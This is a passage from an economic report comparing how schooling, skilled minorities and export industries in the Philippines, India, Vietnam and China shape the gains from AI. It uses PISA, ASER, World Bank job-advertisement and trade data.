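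AI could also remove entry-level jobs. Punongbayan points to American data showing weaker hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. New agents usually learn on simple problems such as password resets, which are also the easiest to automate. He recommends paid apprenticeships that lead to harder work. The AI assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied shortened chats about fairly uncommon problems by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. A similar assistant might let novices start on harder cases, if employers still hire them.

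## India: leading institutes, weak mass schooling and software exports

India's technology industry earns more than twice as much per worker as the Philippine outsourcing industry, yet about half of rural Indian children in Class 5 cannot read a text written for Class 2. Weak average schooling has not kept India from building this industry because exporters recruit from a small, well-trained part of an enormous population. It is less clear how far such a minority can move a country up the value chain, and whether AI will strengthen these workers' position or take over the simple work on which most of them start.

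### What Indian pupils learn

India has taken part in PISA only once, when just two states joined an extension of the 2009 round. They were Tamil Nadu and Himachal Pradesh, according to ACER (2011), the Australian research body that published the results. The Leap Blog's *First PISA results for India* (2012) gives their mathematics scores.

| | 5th percentile | Average | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
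| Tamil Nadu | 241 | 351 | 468 |
| Himachal Pradesh | 223 | 338 | 458 |
| Brazil | 261 | 386 | 531 |
| OECD average | 343 | 496 | 643 |

A pupil at the 95th percentile in Tamil Nadu scored 28 points below the OECD average. In science, ACER estimated that 16% of Tamil Nadu's pupils reached the baseline level, compared with 82% across the OECD.

These scores need some caution because both states missed PISA's standards for sampling students, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *PISA Scores for 10 new Education Systems Announced* (2011). The Wire's *India opts out of PISA 2025* reports that the Indian government blamed the result, 73rd out of 74, on a "cultural disconnect" between the questions and the pupils. India also stayed out of the 2025 round, which covered 91 countries and economies, according to Cormann's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). One advantage of the older data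 is that they describe people who are already at work, since pupils who were 15 in 2009 are now about 32.

ASER Centre's *ASER 2024 National findings* gives more recent figures for rural India. Surveyors visited homes in almost 18,000 villages and tested children one at a time. In Class 5, when most children are about ten, 48.8% could read a Class 2 text and 30.7% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, such as 847 by 7. In Class 8, near the end of compulsory schooling, only 45.8% could do the division.

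Results are improving from this low level. The share of Class 3 children who could subtract rose from 28.2% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2024, when arithmetic results were the best in over a decade. Attendance is no longer the main problem, since 98% of children aged 6 to 14 are enrolled. Phone access is not the main problem either, since almost 90% of rural teenagers aged 14 to 16 have a smartphone at home. Many young Indians can therefore open a chatbot but would struggle to check a written answer that contains a percentage. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that in a government survey of 2.1 million pupils in December 2024, only 28% of those in Class 9 could understand and apply percentages.

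The same survey found large differences between types of school. Careers360's *Parakh Rashtriya Sarvekshan* puts the average Class 6 mathematics score at 43% in state government schools and 61% in central government schools. Central schools teach a small share of children, many of whose parents are civil servants, so the gap reflects family background as well as teaching. Still, some Indian pupils get a much better start than the average suggests.

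### How a low average can yield many engineers

A simple calculation shows how far a large population can make up for low average scores. Suppose India has 20 million pupils a year, with an average score of 350 and a standard deviation of 70, which roughly fits the two states' mathematics results. Suppose a rich country has one million pupils a year, with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 90. If scores follow a bell curve in both countries, the numbers of pupils above three cut-offs are as follows.

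| Score | Indian pupils above it | Rich country's pupils above it |
|---|---|---|
| 420 (about Level 2 in mathematics) | 3,200,000 | 810,000 |
| 500 | 320,000 | 500,000 |
| 600 (near the top-performer level) | 3,600 | 130,000 |

India has four times as many pupils above the lowest cut-off as the rich country does, even though only 16% of Indian pupils reach it. At the highest cut-off, the rich country has more than 30 times as many as India. A large population makes up for a low average when a job requires decent skills, but much less when it requires exceptional ones, because the share of people who qualify shrinks quickly as the cut-off rises.

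India probably has far more top performers than the last row implies. Bell curves are unreliable at the extremes, especially where a few children attend excellent schools and most attend poor ones. For *India Shining and Bharat Drowning* (2010), Jishnu Das and Tristan Zajonc gave secondary pupils in Rajasthan and Orissa questions from an international mathematics test. The two states' averages fell below those of 43 of the 51 countries with data, but their scores were more unequal than anywhere except South Africa. If the two states were representative of India, the country would have four top performers for every ten in the United States, and 200 very weak pupils for every ten there.

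India also selects its best students with unusual rigour. More than a million people a year take the first entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), which have about 18,000 undergraduate places. The IITs owe much of their reputation with employers to this selection, which world rankings hardly measure. In the QS ranking published in June 2025, the highest Indian entry was IIT Delhi, at 123rd, while several Chinese universities were in the top 50. India had 54 institutions on the list, the fourth-largest number of any country, so the top 100 alone is a poor guide to the supply of graduates employers can hire there.

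But the IITs are far too small to staff an industry with millions of workers. Most recruits come from thousands of less selective engineering colleges, where teaching varies widely, and the large software firms have made up for this by training graduates themselves. Infosys, one of the largest, has a residential campus in Mysuru where new employees spend months learning to program. Indian exporters therefore needed recruits who could learn quickly, but did not need them to arrive fully trained.

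### From routine coding to engineering centres

In the 1970s and 1980s, Indian software firms mostly sent programmers to work in clients' offices abroad. Better data links in the 1990s let them do more of the work in India. At the end of that decade, Western companies needed people to search old programs for two-digit years, which would fail in 2000. The work was tedious and required little design, but it introduced Indian firms to banks, insurers and airlines that later gave them larger contracts.

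A software firm moving up the value chain typically starts by writing part of a bank's payment system to the bank's specification, then tests and maintains the whole system, and later decides how a new one should work. Clients pay more for this last kind of work, which requires knowledge of banking as well as programming. The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) describes a similar shift in India from business process outsourcing, such as payroll, to "knowledge process" outsourcing, which involves more analysis.

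Multinationals have also moved engineering and research to India without using an outsourcing firm. Texas Instruments opened a chip-design office in Bengaluru in 1985, and hundreds of companies have since opened similar offices, which the industry calls global capability centres. The industry association Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted about 1,700 centres in the year to March 2024, with 1.9 million employees and $64.6 billion in revenue. Some still do routine accounting, while others design processors, car software or drug trials.

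Export figures don't capture this kind of upgrading well. A centre usually charges its foreign parent its costs plus a fixed margin. If it spends $100 million a year and adds 15%, India records exports of $115 million, whether the engineers fixed minor bugs or designed a product that earns the parent $1 billion. The profit on a successful design appears in the parent's accounts. India gains mainly through higher salaries and engineers who later start or join local firms.

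The World Bank estimates that the industry as a whole provided 5.4 million jobs and 7.5% of GDP in 2023. Nasscom estimated in February 2026 that the industry's revenue would reach about $315 billion in the year to March, or about $53,000 for each of its nearly 6 million workers. Revenue per worker would then be about two and a half times the Philippine figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Indian total includes hardware and sales to Indian customers, but a gap this wide suggests that Indian workers do more valuable tasks on average.

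### Job advertisements after ChatGPT

The best evidence on AI's early effect comes from the World Bank's study of 28 million online job advertisements in South Asia between August 2020 and February 2025, the vast majority of them in India. The Bank scored each occupation on its exposure to AI and on complementarity, which is how far the job would still need a person because it involves, for example, face-to-face contact or responsibility for decisions. Lawyers score high on both. Call-centre agents and application programmers have high exposure but low complementarity, which makes them easier to replace.

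The researchers then compared how advertisements for more and less exposed occupations changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If advertisements for electricians doubled from 100 to 200 while those for programmers rose from 100 to 160, the estimated effect would be a 20% fall, because programmers' advertisements would have reached 200 had they kept pace. Employers would still be looking for more programmers than before.

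This affects how to interpret the headline result, a fall of about 20% in monthly listings for the most exposed and most replaceable white-collar jobs. The Bank also reports that listings for highly exposed jobs with low complementarity grew by an average of 41%, compared with 96% for the least exposed jobs. AI seems to have slowed the growth of such jobs in India, which is less severe than a collapse but still serious for a country with so many young people looking for office work.

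| Comparison | Relative change in advertisements after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Call-centre agents against machine operators | −24% |
| Entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's, against those as exposed as an electrician's | −21% |
| More against less exposed jobs that require only secondary school | −24% |
| More against less exposed jobs that require a degree | No change |
| Business services against other jobs | −35% |

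Some of this supports the schooling argument. Employers kept advertising jobs exposed to AI for graduates but cut back on those for people who had only finished secondary school. Senior jobs held up too, which suggests that experience offers similar protection. But jobs that require a degree usually involve different work, so the comparison doesn't show that a call-centre agent would be safer with a degree.

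The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report gives a much smaller figure, a 1.6% fall in job postings across 196,202 South Asian firms that had been hiring before ChatGPT. The text describes this as the overall decline in postings, but the chart note defines it more narrowly, as the change associated with moving from a firm at the 25th percentile of AI exposure to one at the 75th. The estimate also averages over all kinds of firms and occupations, including many that AI hardly affects, whereas the 20% figure covers only the most replaceable jobs.

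The fall was larger among globally connected firms than among purely local ones. The Bank attributes this to how easily multinationals can move a task to another country, or drop it, once software can do it. Slower adoption by local firms could also explain the difference. Either way, the jobs most at risk are in the firms that have done the most to bring better-paid work to India.

A slump in the technology industry could also explain the timing. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and were already cutting back in late 2022, as interest rates rose. The study's method removes changes that affected all occupations equally, but not a slump that hit programmers harder than electricians. The pattern across jobs doesn't rule out this explanation, because the exposed occupations that were unaffected, such as lawyers, teachers and architects, are mostly outside the technology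 industry, so a technology slump wouldn't have affected them either.

The export figures are more encouraging. India's technology-services exports kept growing until at least mid-2025 while hiring slowed, and *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) describes a surge in exports alongside rapid AI adoption in outsourcing. If foreign clients had been using AI to take their work back, exports should have weakened. Rising exports with slower hiring are more consistent with Indian firms producing more per worker, although multi-year contracts could delay any loss of exports.

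### Revenue and hiring at the largest exporters

The table uses results that two exporters, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, published in January 2026 to compare the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter a year earlier.

| | Workers, end of 2024 | Workers, end of 2025 | Change in workers | Change in dollar revenue | Change in revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 607,000 | 582,000 | −4.1% | −0.4% | +3.9% |
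| Infosys | 323,000 | 337,000 | +4.2% | +3.2% | −0.9% |

TCS and Infosys are in the same business and have access to the same AI tools, but their staffing moved in opposite directions. TCS announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, mostly in middle and senior grades, and its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills rather than AI. This differs from the pattern in job advertisements, which show junior workers losing out. TCS's revenue also suffered because a large contract with an Indian telephone company was winding down. Infosys hired more people and earned slightly less per employee.

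For the whole industry, Nasscom's estimates imply that revenue grew by about 6% in the year to March 2026 and the workforce by about 2%, so revenue per worker rose by about 4% before adjusting for inflation. A one-year rise of this size could come from AI, a better mix of contracts or higher prices, but it is consistent with upgrading.

Clients also know that AI speeds up programming, and they ask for discounts when they renew contracts. An exporter that charges by the hour loses revenue whenever its staff finish sooner. If a task that took 100 hours at $40 now takes 70, the bill falls from $4,000 to $2,800. Under a fixed price of $3,400, the client saves $600 and the exporter earns about $49 an hour. Firms therefore have good reason to move to fixed prices. To set those prices, they need engineers who can estimate how long a project will take with AI, who are scarcer than programmers.

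### Whether a skilled minority is enough

India's record can be read as showing that a skilled minority is enough to move a country's exports into better-paid work. The software industry's history supports this reading. The industry employs only about 1% of India's workforce, and its companies moved from correcting dates in software to designing chips while most of the country's children were learning very little. This contradicts the strong form of the schooling argument, that average skills cap what a country can gain.

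The group that built India's software export industry also seems to have been the first in the country to adopt AI. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Fan and Nguyen's AI concentration index showed that time savings in India also go mostly to well-paid occupations. These figures overstate how concentrated AI use is, because Claude attracts programmers everywhere, and free and discounted AI subscriptions may since have brought in other kinds of user.

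The other reading is that weak mass schooling keeps the gains inside this group. The World Bank finds that high-skill services provide no more than 3% of jobs even in India and the Philippines. That limits how much the industry can help the whole country. If the technology industry accounts for 7.5% of GDP, doubling its output would raise GDP by 7.5%, while a 10% increase in the output of the rest of the economy would raise it by more than 9% and directly reach farmers, shopkeepers and builders.

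The gains clearly stay within a small group, but schooling is only one possible reason, and the World Bank's regional study describes several others. Indian workers rarely move between states. Migration between neighbouring districts is at least 50% higher when both are in the same state, even after allowing for language. A young woman in rural Bihar may have the skills for a job in Bengaluru but no relatives or affordable housing there, and no access to the subsidised food she gets at home. Labour rules also encourage manufacturers to stay below ten workers, and small firms use AI less. Across South Asia, 60% of formal workers are in jobs exposed to AI, compared with 17% of informal workers.

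Graduate unemployment is another reason to doubt that schooling is the only obstacle. The International Labour Organization put unemployment at 29% for young Indian graduates in 2022, against about 3% for young people who could not read or write. Part of the gap exists because poorer people can't afford to wait for a suitable job. But if a shortage of educated workers were the only constraint on the economy, employers would be competing for these graduates. Either many degrees teach too little, which fits the school surveys, or the economy creates too few jobs that use them, and more years of education would not fix either problem.

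A small skilled group was enough to start India's software export industry and move it up the value chain, but most Indians still don't have higher-value work. Better schools would probably help with that, especially if workers could also move to where the jobs are. AI could weaken even the export industry's progress if firms stop hiring beginners.

### The graduates who leave

The skilled minority is also smaller than India's exam results suggest, because many of its members emigrate. In *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration* (2023), Prithwiraj Choudhury, Ina Ganguli and Patrick Gaulé traced the 1,000 highest scorers in the 2010 entrance exam for the IITs. About 36% had moved abroad, as had 62% of the top 100. The World Bank's regional study reports that the vast majority of AI researchers from South Asia whose papers were chosen for oral presentation at a leading AI conference also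 emigrate.

Emigration has also brought India some benefits. Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales argue in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (2017) that the chance of an American work visa led more Indians to study computer science. Most never got a visa, and others came home when theirs expired, so India ended up with more programmers than it would otherwise have had. Indian-born managers abroad also helped send contracts to firms they knew.

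The chance of a visa to work abroad encourages people to train, which helps India's supply of programmers more than its supply of researchers. If 100,000 people train as programmers in the hope of getting one of 20,000 visas, 80,000 stay in India. But a research group that loses its three best members may have nobody left who can lead it. India can therefore keep enough skilled people to use and adapt AI while remaining short of those who could build the most capable models.

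### What Indian-built models show

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, is a useful test of the skills that remain. Its founders, Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, earned first degrees at IITs and doctorates in the United States and Switzerland, then returned to India. In April 2025 the Indian government chose the company to build a national language model and gave it access to about 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

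The company's first large release that year, Sarvam-M, was an open-weight model from the French company Mistral that Sarvam had trained further on Indian languages, mathematics and programming. Critics asked why a national project needed to build on a French model, and few people downloaded Sarvam-M at first. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters, and later released both for anyone to download.

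Training a model of that size from scratch is hard because engineers have to clean trillions of words of text, keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and notice early when training goes wrong. Sarvam's success shows that India has people who can do this, and that a company needs relatively few of them. It doesn't show how capable the average Indian graduate is, and Sarvam's models are well behind the best American and Chinese ones.

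A lack of money and chips explains much of that gap. India's national AI programme has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, a tiny fraction of what the largest American cloud companies spend in one. With the same budget, India would still be far behind even if it had twice as many brilliant researchers. Better-funded laboratories would probably also persuade more researchers to stay, so the shortage of talent is partly due to the shortage of money.

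Sarvam's work on speech may matter more for the rest of the population. The company builds tools that recognize and produce speech in Indian languages, for which American models have had less training data. Some of these tools work through calls on basic phones. A farmer who can't read a Class 2 text could ask such a service about a crop disease or a government payment. Researchers would need a trial like the one in Kenya to find out whether the service left her better off.

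## Vietnam: high test scores and electronics exports at a low income

If learning limits what a country can gain from AI, Vietnam should gain more than its income predicts. Its national income was $4,490 per person in 2024, according to World Bank data compiled by WENR, an education news service. Income in the Philippines was almost the same, but Vietnamese 15-year-olds scored 84 points higher in science and 72 points higher in mathematics than Filipino students in the 2025 round of PISA. Vietnam has also become one of the developing world's largest exporters of electronics, although foreign companies own most of the factories. There is much less evidence that good schools have given Vietnam an unusual lead in using AI.

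### Five rounds of PISA

Vietnam outscored many rich countries when it first took part in PISA in 2012. In the table, the 2015 scores come from CAND's *Vietnamese students score high at PISA tests*, the 2018 scores from VietnamPlus' *Vietnam gets high scores but not named in PISA 2018 ranking*, and the 2025 scores from the Singapore Ministry of Education's *Mean scores of participating education systems in PISA 2025*. The other scores are the OECD's published averages.

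| Round | Mathematics | Reading | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 511 | 508 | 528 |
| 2015 | 495 | 487 | 525 |
| 2018 | 496 | 505 | 543 |
| 2022 | 469 | 462 | 472 |
| 2025 | 443 | 392 | 457 |

The rounds aren't comparable, so the apparent collapse in scores, especially in reading, may not reflect a real decline. The OECD left Vietnam out of the 2018 ranking because its pupils' pattern of right and wrong answers differed too much from the pattern elsewhere. In the country note for Vietnam in *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I and II)*, the OECD warns against comparing Vietnam's 2022 scores with its earlier ones, or its 2022 reading scores with other countries'. Vietnamese pupils first took the test on computers in 2025, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam outpaces regional peers in science* (2026). In every earlier round they used paper booklets based on the 2012 version of the test.

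Vietnam's 2025 results are still good for a country with its income, but less remarkable than its reputation suggests. It beat Thailand and Malaysia, both richer countries, in science and mathematics. In reading it only matched them, and Dân trí's *PISA 2025* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that nearly 60% of Vietnamese pupils fell below the baseline. In computational problem solving, Vietnam scored 461, behind Thailand's 476 and Malaysia's 484. The argument about AI therefore depends on which subject matters most. Mathematics and science seem more relevant to engineering, but using a chatbot by text requires reading.

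### The missing 15-year-olds

Many Vietnamese teenagers never take the PISA test. Lower secondary school ends with ninth grade, at about age 15, and pupils usually have to pass a competitive exam to enter a state upper secondary school. In 2022, 94% of the Vietnamese pupils who took PISA were in tenth grade, so the sample contained few who had failed to get a place or had left to work.

Vietnam's 2015 PISA sample represented only 48.5% of the country's 15-year-olds, according to Education Today's *Not-in-School 15YOs distort Australian position on the PISA league table* (2017). The OECD's *Viet Nam* (2019) puts coverage at about 70% in 2018, and it was 68% in 2022. FFT Education Datalab's *Why does Vietnam do so well in PISA?* (2017) estimates that Vietnam's "real" performance in 2015 was 50 to 60 points below its official scores, which would put it 47th in the world.

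When the OECD studies how countries change over time, it handles this problem by looking at the best-performing quarter of the whole age group, including teenagers outside school, and assuming that nearly all of that quarter are in school. Where everyone takes the test, this quarter is the top 25% of pupils. In Vietnam in 2015, it was roughly the top 52% of those tested (25 ÷ 48.5). Comparing average pupils in Vietnam and elsewhere therefore set a fairly select group against a much broader one.

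Even after correcting the scores for children outside school, Dang, Glewwe and colleagues (2020) found in *What Explains Vietnam's Exceptional Performance in Education Relative to Other Countries?* that Vietnam did far better than its income predicted. FFT Education Datalab's rank of 47th is compatible with this finding, because Vietnam was the poorest or second-poorest participant.

A worst-case calculation for 2022 leads to the same conclusion. That year, 72% of the Vietnamese pupils tested reached Level 2 in mathematics. The sample represented 68% of the age group, so if none of the other teenagers could reach Level 2, the share for the whole age group would be 49% (0.72 × 0.68). In the Philippines, only 16% reached Level 2 even among those in school.

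Primary school test scores provide a separate check, because nearly all children attend primary school. In an earlier version of the same research, Glewwe, Lee and colleagues (2017) put Vietnam's primary completion rate at 97%. Vietnam had the highest reading and mathematics scores in a 2024 test of fifth-graders in seven Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and the Philippines (Việt Nam News, *Việt Nam tops Southeast Asia in reading and maths*, 2025).

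### Why Vietnamese pupils do well

Nobody has fully explained Vietnam's high scores. Dang and colleagues split the difference in scores between Vietnam and other countries into two parts. The first is due to differences in the characteristics of pupils and schools, such as parents' education or class size. The second is due to the same characteristics being associated with higher scores in Vietnam. For example, Vietnamese pupils might have more books at home, or each book might be associated with a larger gain in reading. The second part accounted for most of the difference. In the 2023 journal version, they report that everything PISA measured about children, homes and schools explained at most about 30% of Vietnam's exceptional results in mathematics and reading.

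The researchers call the second part greater "productivity", but the term largely covers what they could not explain. It might reflect better teaching, a more focused curriculum, parents who expect more, or private coaching. In PISA 2025, 97% of Vietnamese students had extra science lessons outside normal classes, the highest share of any participant. Dang and colleagues found that coaching and motivation could explain only part of the result.

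High spending does not explain Vietnam's test scores. The country spent about $13,800 on each pupil between the ages of 6 and 15, adjusted for local prices, and the OECD finds that countries spending less than $75,000 usually get better results when they spend more. About a third of Vietnamese pupils in 2022 were among the poorest fifth of all students who took PISA, and they averaged 438 in mathematics, among the highest scores for students from such backgrounds.

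The best evidence that schools themselves help explain Vietnam's high scores is Abhijeet Singh's *Learning More with Every Year* (2020), a study of younger children in Ethiopia, India, Peru and Vietnam. It found that a year of primary school raised test scores more in Vietnam than in the other countries. Much of the gap in scores between Vietnam and the others appeared after children started school, which differences between families alone would not easily explain.

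### Test scores and economic growth

Vietnam's test scores are much more unusual than its years of schooling. Many teenagers leave school after ninth grade, and fewer than a third of workers have a degree or vocational certificate. Vietnam therefore has a special advantage only if growth depends on what pupils learn rather than on how many years they spend in school.

Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared test scores with years of schooling in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012). They averaged each of 50 countries' scores on international mathematics and science tests between 1964 and 2003. They then estimated how well those averages, years of schooling and income in 1960 predicted growth in income per person between 1960 and 2000.

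| What the regression includes besides income in 1960 | Extra annual growth per year of schooling | Extra annual growth per 100 test points | Variation in growth explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 0.37 points | – | 25% |
| Years of schooling and test scores | 0.03 points | 2.0 points | 73% |

Once the regression includes test scores, extra years of schooling add almost nothing to predicted growth. This suggests that a year in which pupils learn little does little for growth. School still matters, because most pupils learn what the tests measure there. A country with scores 50 points higher than another's would grow about one percentage point faster each year, and after 40 years its income would be about 49% higher than it would otherwise have been (1.01^40 ≈ 1.49).

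Growth could also raise test scores, since countries that grow richer can pay for better schools. This is a concern because many of the tests took place after much of the growth they were supposed to explain. Hanushek and Woessmann therefore also compared tests taken by the mid-1980s with growth between 1980 and 2000, in the smaller group of countries with early scores, and found that higher scores still went with faster growth.

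They also found that immigrants in the United States who had gone to school in countries with high test scores earned more than those who had gone to school in countries with low scores. Home-country scores made no such difference for immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools. This makes it less likely that test scores merely reflect a culture of hard work, which children would bring with them wherever they studied. But it supports an effect of schooling on wages, not necessarily on a country's growth.

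The sample of fifty countries is also small, and the estimated effect falls by about a third without the fast-growing, high-scoring East Asian economies. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye, in *A New Global Policy Regime Founded on Invalid Statistics?* (2017), found a much weaker relationship when they compared test scores with growth after the pupils had started work. The evidence suggests that test scores predict growth better than years of schooling do, but the estimate of two percentage points is probably too precise to use for planning.

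Vietnam was not among the original 50 countries, so it provides a rough test of the result. If the result holds, Vietnam's test-score advantage of about 80 points over the Philippines should make its economy grow about 1.6 percentage points faster. Vietnam's income per person has grown by over 5% a year since 1990, compared with less than 3% in the Philippines. Vietnam started far poorer and has now caught up. Its faster growth fits the theory, but Vietnam also opened its economy to private business and foreign investors from the late 1980s, and countries that start far behind can grow faster.

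Hanushek and Woessmann found that top pupils matter too. Countries where 10 percentage points more pupils reached a basic level grew 0.3 points faster a year, while those where 10 points more reached a high level grew 1.3 points faster, though the second increase is much harder to achieve. Vietnam teaches ordinary pupils well but has fewer top performers. In PISA 2025, 4.2% of its pupils were top performers in at least one subject, against an OECD average of 11.9%.

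### AI use in Vietnam

Vietnam's AI use does not stand out as clearly as its test scores. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which explains how Microsoft makes its estimates, reports that countries' ranks for AI use closely follow their ranks for income, with a correlation of 0.83. Jordan has an income close to Vietnam's and scored 50 points lower in science, yet it ranked 29th in the world in mid-2025, with 25.4% of working-age people using AI. Despite its better schools, Vietnam was not in the top 30, so its rate must have been below that of Costa Rica, which ranked 30th with 25.1%. Vietnam could still have been above average for its income, since the worldwide rate was 15%.

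Surveys of students and teachers give a more favourable picture. In PISA 2025, 93.8% of Vietnamese students said they used AI chatbots at least occasionally to help them learn, compared with 79% across OECD countries. They were also more likely to use AI to draft assignments (88.3% against 68%) and to research new topics (81.8% against 71%). VOV, Vietnam's state radio, reports that 64% of Vietnamese teachers had used AI in their teaching, compared with an OECD average of 36%, though 71% said their schools lacked the infrastructure for it.

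Vietnam's schools clearly use AI a lot for the country's income, since most OECD countries are much richer. The surveys are still weak evidence about the whole population, because they leave out teenagers who have left school and count occasional use. Heavy use also doesn't show that students use AI well. About 70% of the students said that someone had taught them to evaluate information from AI, but many of them cannot reliably find the main idea of a fairly long text. Vietnam's education ministry wants tests that measure what students can do without AI.

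There is less evidence about workers, beyond OpenAI's listing of Vietnam and Pakistan as leaders in advanced use. *Unlocking Vietnam's AI Potential* (2025), a report by the consultancy Strand Partners for Amazon Web Services, estimates from a survey of Vietnamese firms that 18% used AI. About three-quarters of the firms using AI had not gone beyond basic applications. Amazon sells AI services, so it has an interest in showing that demand is growing, but other surveys have found similarly shallow use in rich and poor countries.

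Together, the measures suggest that Vietnam uses AI somewhat more than its income predicts, and much more in schools. None shows that Vietnamese workers get more out of the same tool than workers in countries with weaker schools. A trial that gave the same AI assistant to comparable workers in Vietnam and the Philippines would test this directly.

### Who earns the money from electronics

Vietnam has benefited more visibly from making AI hardware than from using AI. In 2025 it exported goods worth about $475 billion. Computers, electronic products and parts made up about $108 billion of that, nearly 50% more than they had the year before. Along with Malaysia, Thailand and Mexico, Vietnam is one of the main developing-country suppliers of such hardware outside China. Trade statistics put ordinary laptops in the same broad groups as equipment for data centres, so they can't show exactly how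 much of this is for AI. Companies have also moved production from China to Vietnam to avoid American tariffs.

The World Bank finds a large overlap between countries where many people use AI and countries that export goods or services in the AI supply chain. But Vietnam's factories would benefit from American companies' spending on data centres even if nobody in Vietnam used a chatbot, so higher exports of AI hardware are not evidence that using AI moves a country up the value chain.

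The export total also overstates what Vietnam earns. According to the OECD's trade statistics, foreign inputs made up about half the value of Vietnam's exports in 2020, and a larger share in electronics. Some of the domestic value added also leaves the country, because it includes the profits of foreign-owned factories. Suppose a factory exports a $400 device, of which $160 is domestic value added. If $60 goes to Vietnamese workers, $30 to Vietnamese suppliers and $70 to the Korean owner as profit, Vietnam earns only $90, plus any tax on the profit.

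Foreign-invested companies accounted for about 77% of Vietnam's exports in 2025. Samsung makes around half of its phones there. Such companies have brought millions of jobs, but few Vietnamese firms sell them sophisticated parts. In *Viet Nam 2045* (2024), the World Bank reports that the share of Vietnamese firms taking part in international supply chains fell from 35% in 2009 to 18% in 2023. In China, by contrast, local firms learned to make more of the iPhone's parts, which raised the country's share of the phone's cost.

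Vietnam has still moved up the value chain. It once exported mainly rice, shoes and clothes, and its factories now assemble phones and computers. Good schools probably helped, because a factory needs thousands of workers who can follow written instructions and technicians who can keep machines running. But investors also came for low wages, ports, political stability, trade agreements and a border with China, where most of the parts come from.

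### From assembling chips to designing them

The next step is clearest in chipmaking. Engineers first decide what a chip should do, describe its circuits in code, lay them out and check the design for errors. A fabrication plant then prints the circuits on silicon. Finally, an assembly plant cuts the silicon into chips, then packages and tests them. Vietnam has mostly done assembly and testing. Intel opened a large plant for this work in Ho Chi Minh City in 2010, and the American company Amkor opened another near Hanoi in 2023.

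Vietnam also has several thousand chip designers, but most work for foreign companies such as Marvell, Synopsys and Renesas, usually on part of a larger design. To change this, the government adopted a strategy in 2024 that aims for at least 100 design companies, one small fabrication plant and ten packaging and testing plants by 2030. It also plans to train 50,000 people for the industry by then, including 15,000 designers. In January 2026 the state-owned company Viettel began building the fabrication plant near Hanoi. The government expects only 10–15% of the industry's revenue in 2030 to be value added in Vietnam.

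A shortage of able pupils does not seem to be the obstacle. About 5% of the pupils in Vietnam's 2022 PISA sample were top performers in mathematics. The sample represented 939,500 teenagers, so that is about 47,000 in a single year group, nearly as many people as the government wants to train by 2030. Most of them will choose other careers, and those who choose chip design will need to learn far more than school mathematics. To teach them, universities need laboratories, expensive design software and lecturers who have worked on real chips. Graduates then need several years beside experienced designers, but companies are reluctant to give beginners important work because a mistake that reaches the fabrication plant can cost millions of dollars.

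Malaysia has moved further up the electronics value chain than Vietnam, despite lower test scores. Intel opened an assembly plant in Penang in 1972, and other foreign chip companies followed. They gradually moved testing, engineering and some design work there. In 1989 the companies and the state government set up a shared training centre, so that firms could teach the skills they needed without each paying for its own school. Some engineers later left to start local companies, such as ViTrox, which makes machines that inspect chips and circuit boards. In 2025 the Malaysian design company SkyeChip presented an AI processor for devices such as cars and robots. It is far less powerful than the chips used to train leading AI models.

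The people who designed Malaysia's chips left school before PISA 2025, so the country's share of top performers in that test, less than a fifth of Vietnam's, doesn't show that schooling is unimportant. In 1999, Malaysian eighth-graders scored 519 in mathematics in an international test, above the average of 487 and the American score of 502. Those pupils are now about 41, old enough to lead a design team. Malaysia's PISA scores in mathematics have since fallen at a rate of 62 points a decade, which could make it harder to find their successors.

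Even with good engineers, Malaysia took about half a century to get this far, and it still earns most of its chip revenue from assembly, packaging and testing. In 2025 the government agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for access to its chip designs and for training 10,000 engineers. Local companies can build on these designs, but they still need customers willing to trust a new supplier. Many Malaysian engineers also leave for Singapore, where employers pay much more.

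Good schooling has not yet been enough to move Vietnam from assembly to design. However, Vietnam began attracting large electronics plants decades after Malaysia, so it is too early to say it has missed the opportunity its schools created. Malaysia's progress also required foreign companies willing to hand over engineering work, long practical experience, and local firms able to use that experience. Vietnam has the foreign companies and many young people to train, but few Vietnamese firms where experienced designers could take charge of a whole product. AI tools may shorten the training of new designers, as they did for call-centre agents, but companies in Penang or Bengaluru can buy the same tools.

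## China: home-trained engineers and the building of AI models

China is the one developing economy whose companies build AI models close to the best in the world. Its income per person is about three times Vietnam's, but the World Bank still classifies it as middle-income. Most of the engineers who built its models studied at Chinese universities, so China seems to be the best example of a country reaching the top of the AI supply chain through education. But Chinese universities grew over the same decades as the companies that hired their graduates and the investors that funded those companies. The average Chinese worker has also had much less schooling than these engineers.

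### The growth of the universities

In 1999 the Chinese government told universities to admit about 50% more students than the year before, and it kept raising the number afterwards. It also gave extra money to about a hundred universities through two programmes that began in the 1990s, with the most going to 39 of them.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Gross enrolment rate in higher education | 30% (2012) | 61.3% (2025) |
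| Doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 7,520 (2000) | 50,970 (2022) |
| Mainland universities in the Shanghai ranking's top 500 | 32 (2016) | 115 (2026) |
| Tsinghua University's place in the Times Higher Education ranking | 47th (about ten years ago) | 11th (2027 edition) |

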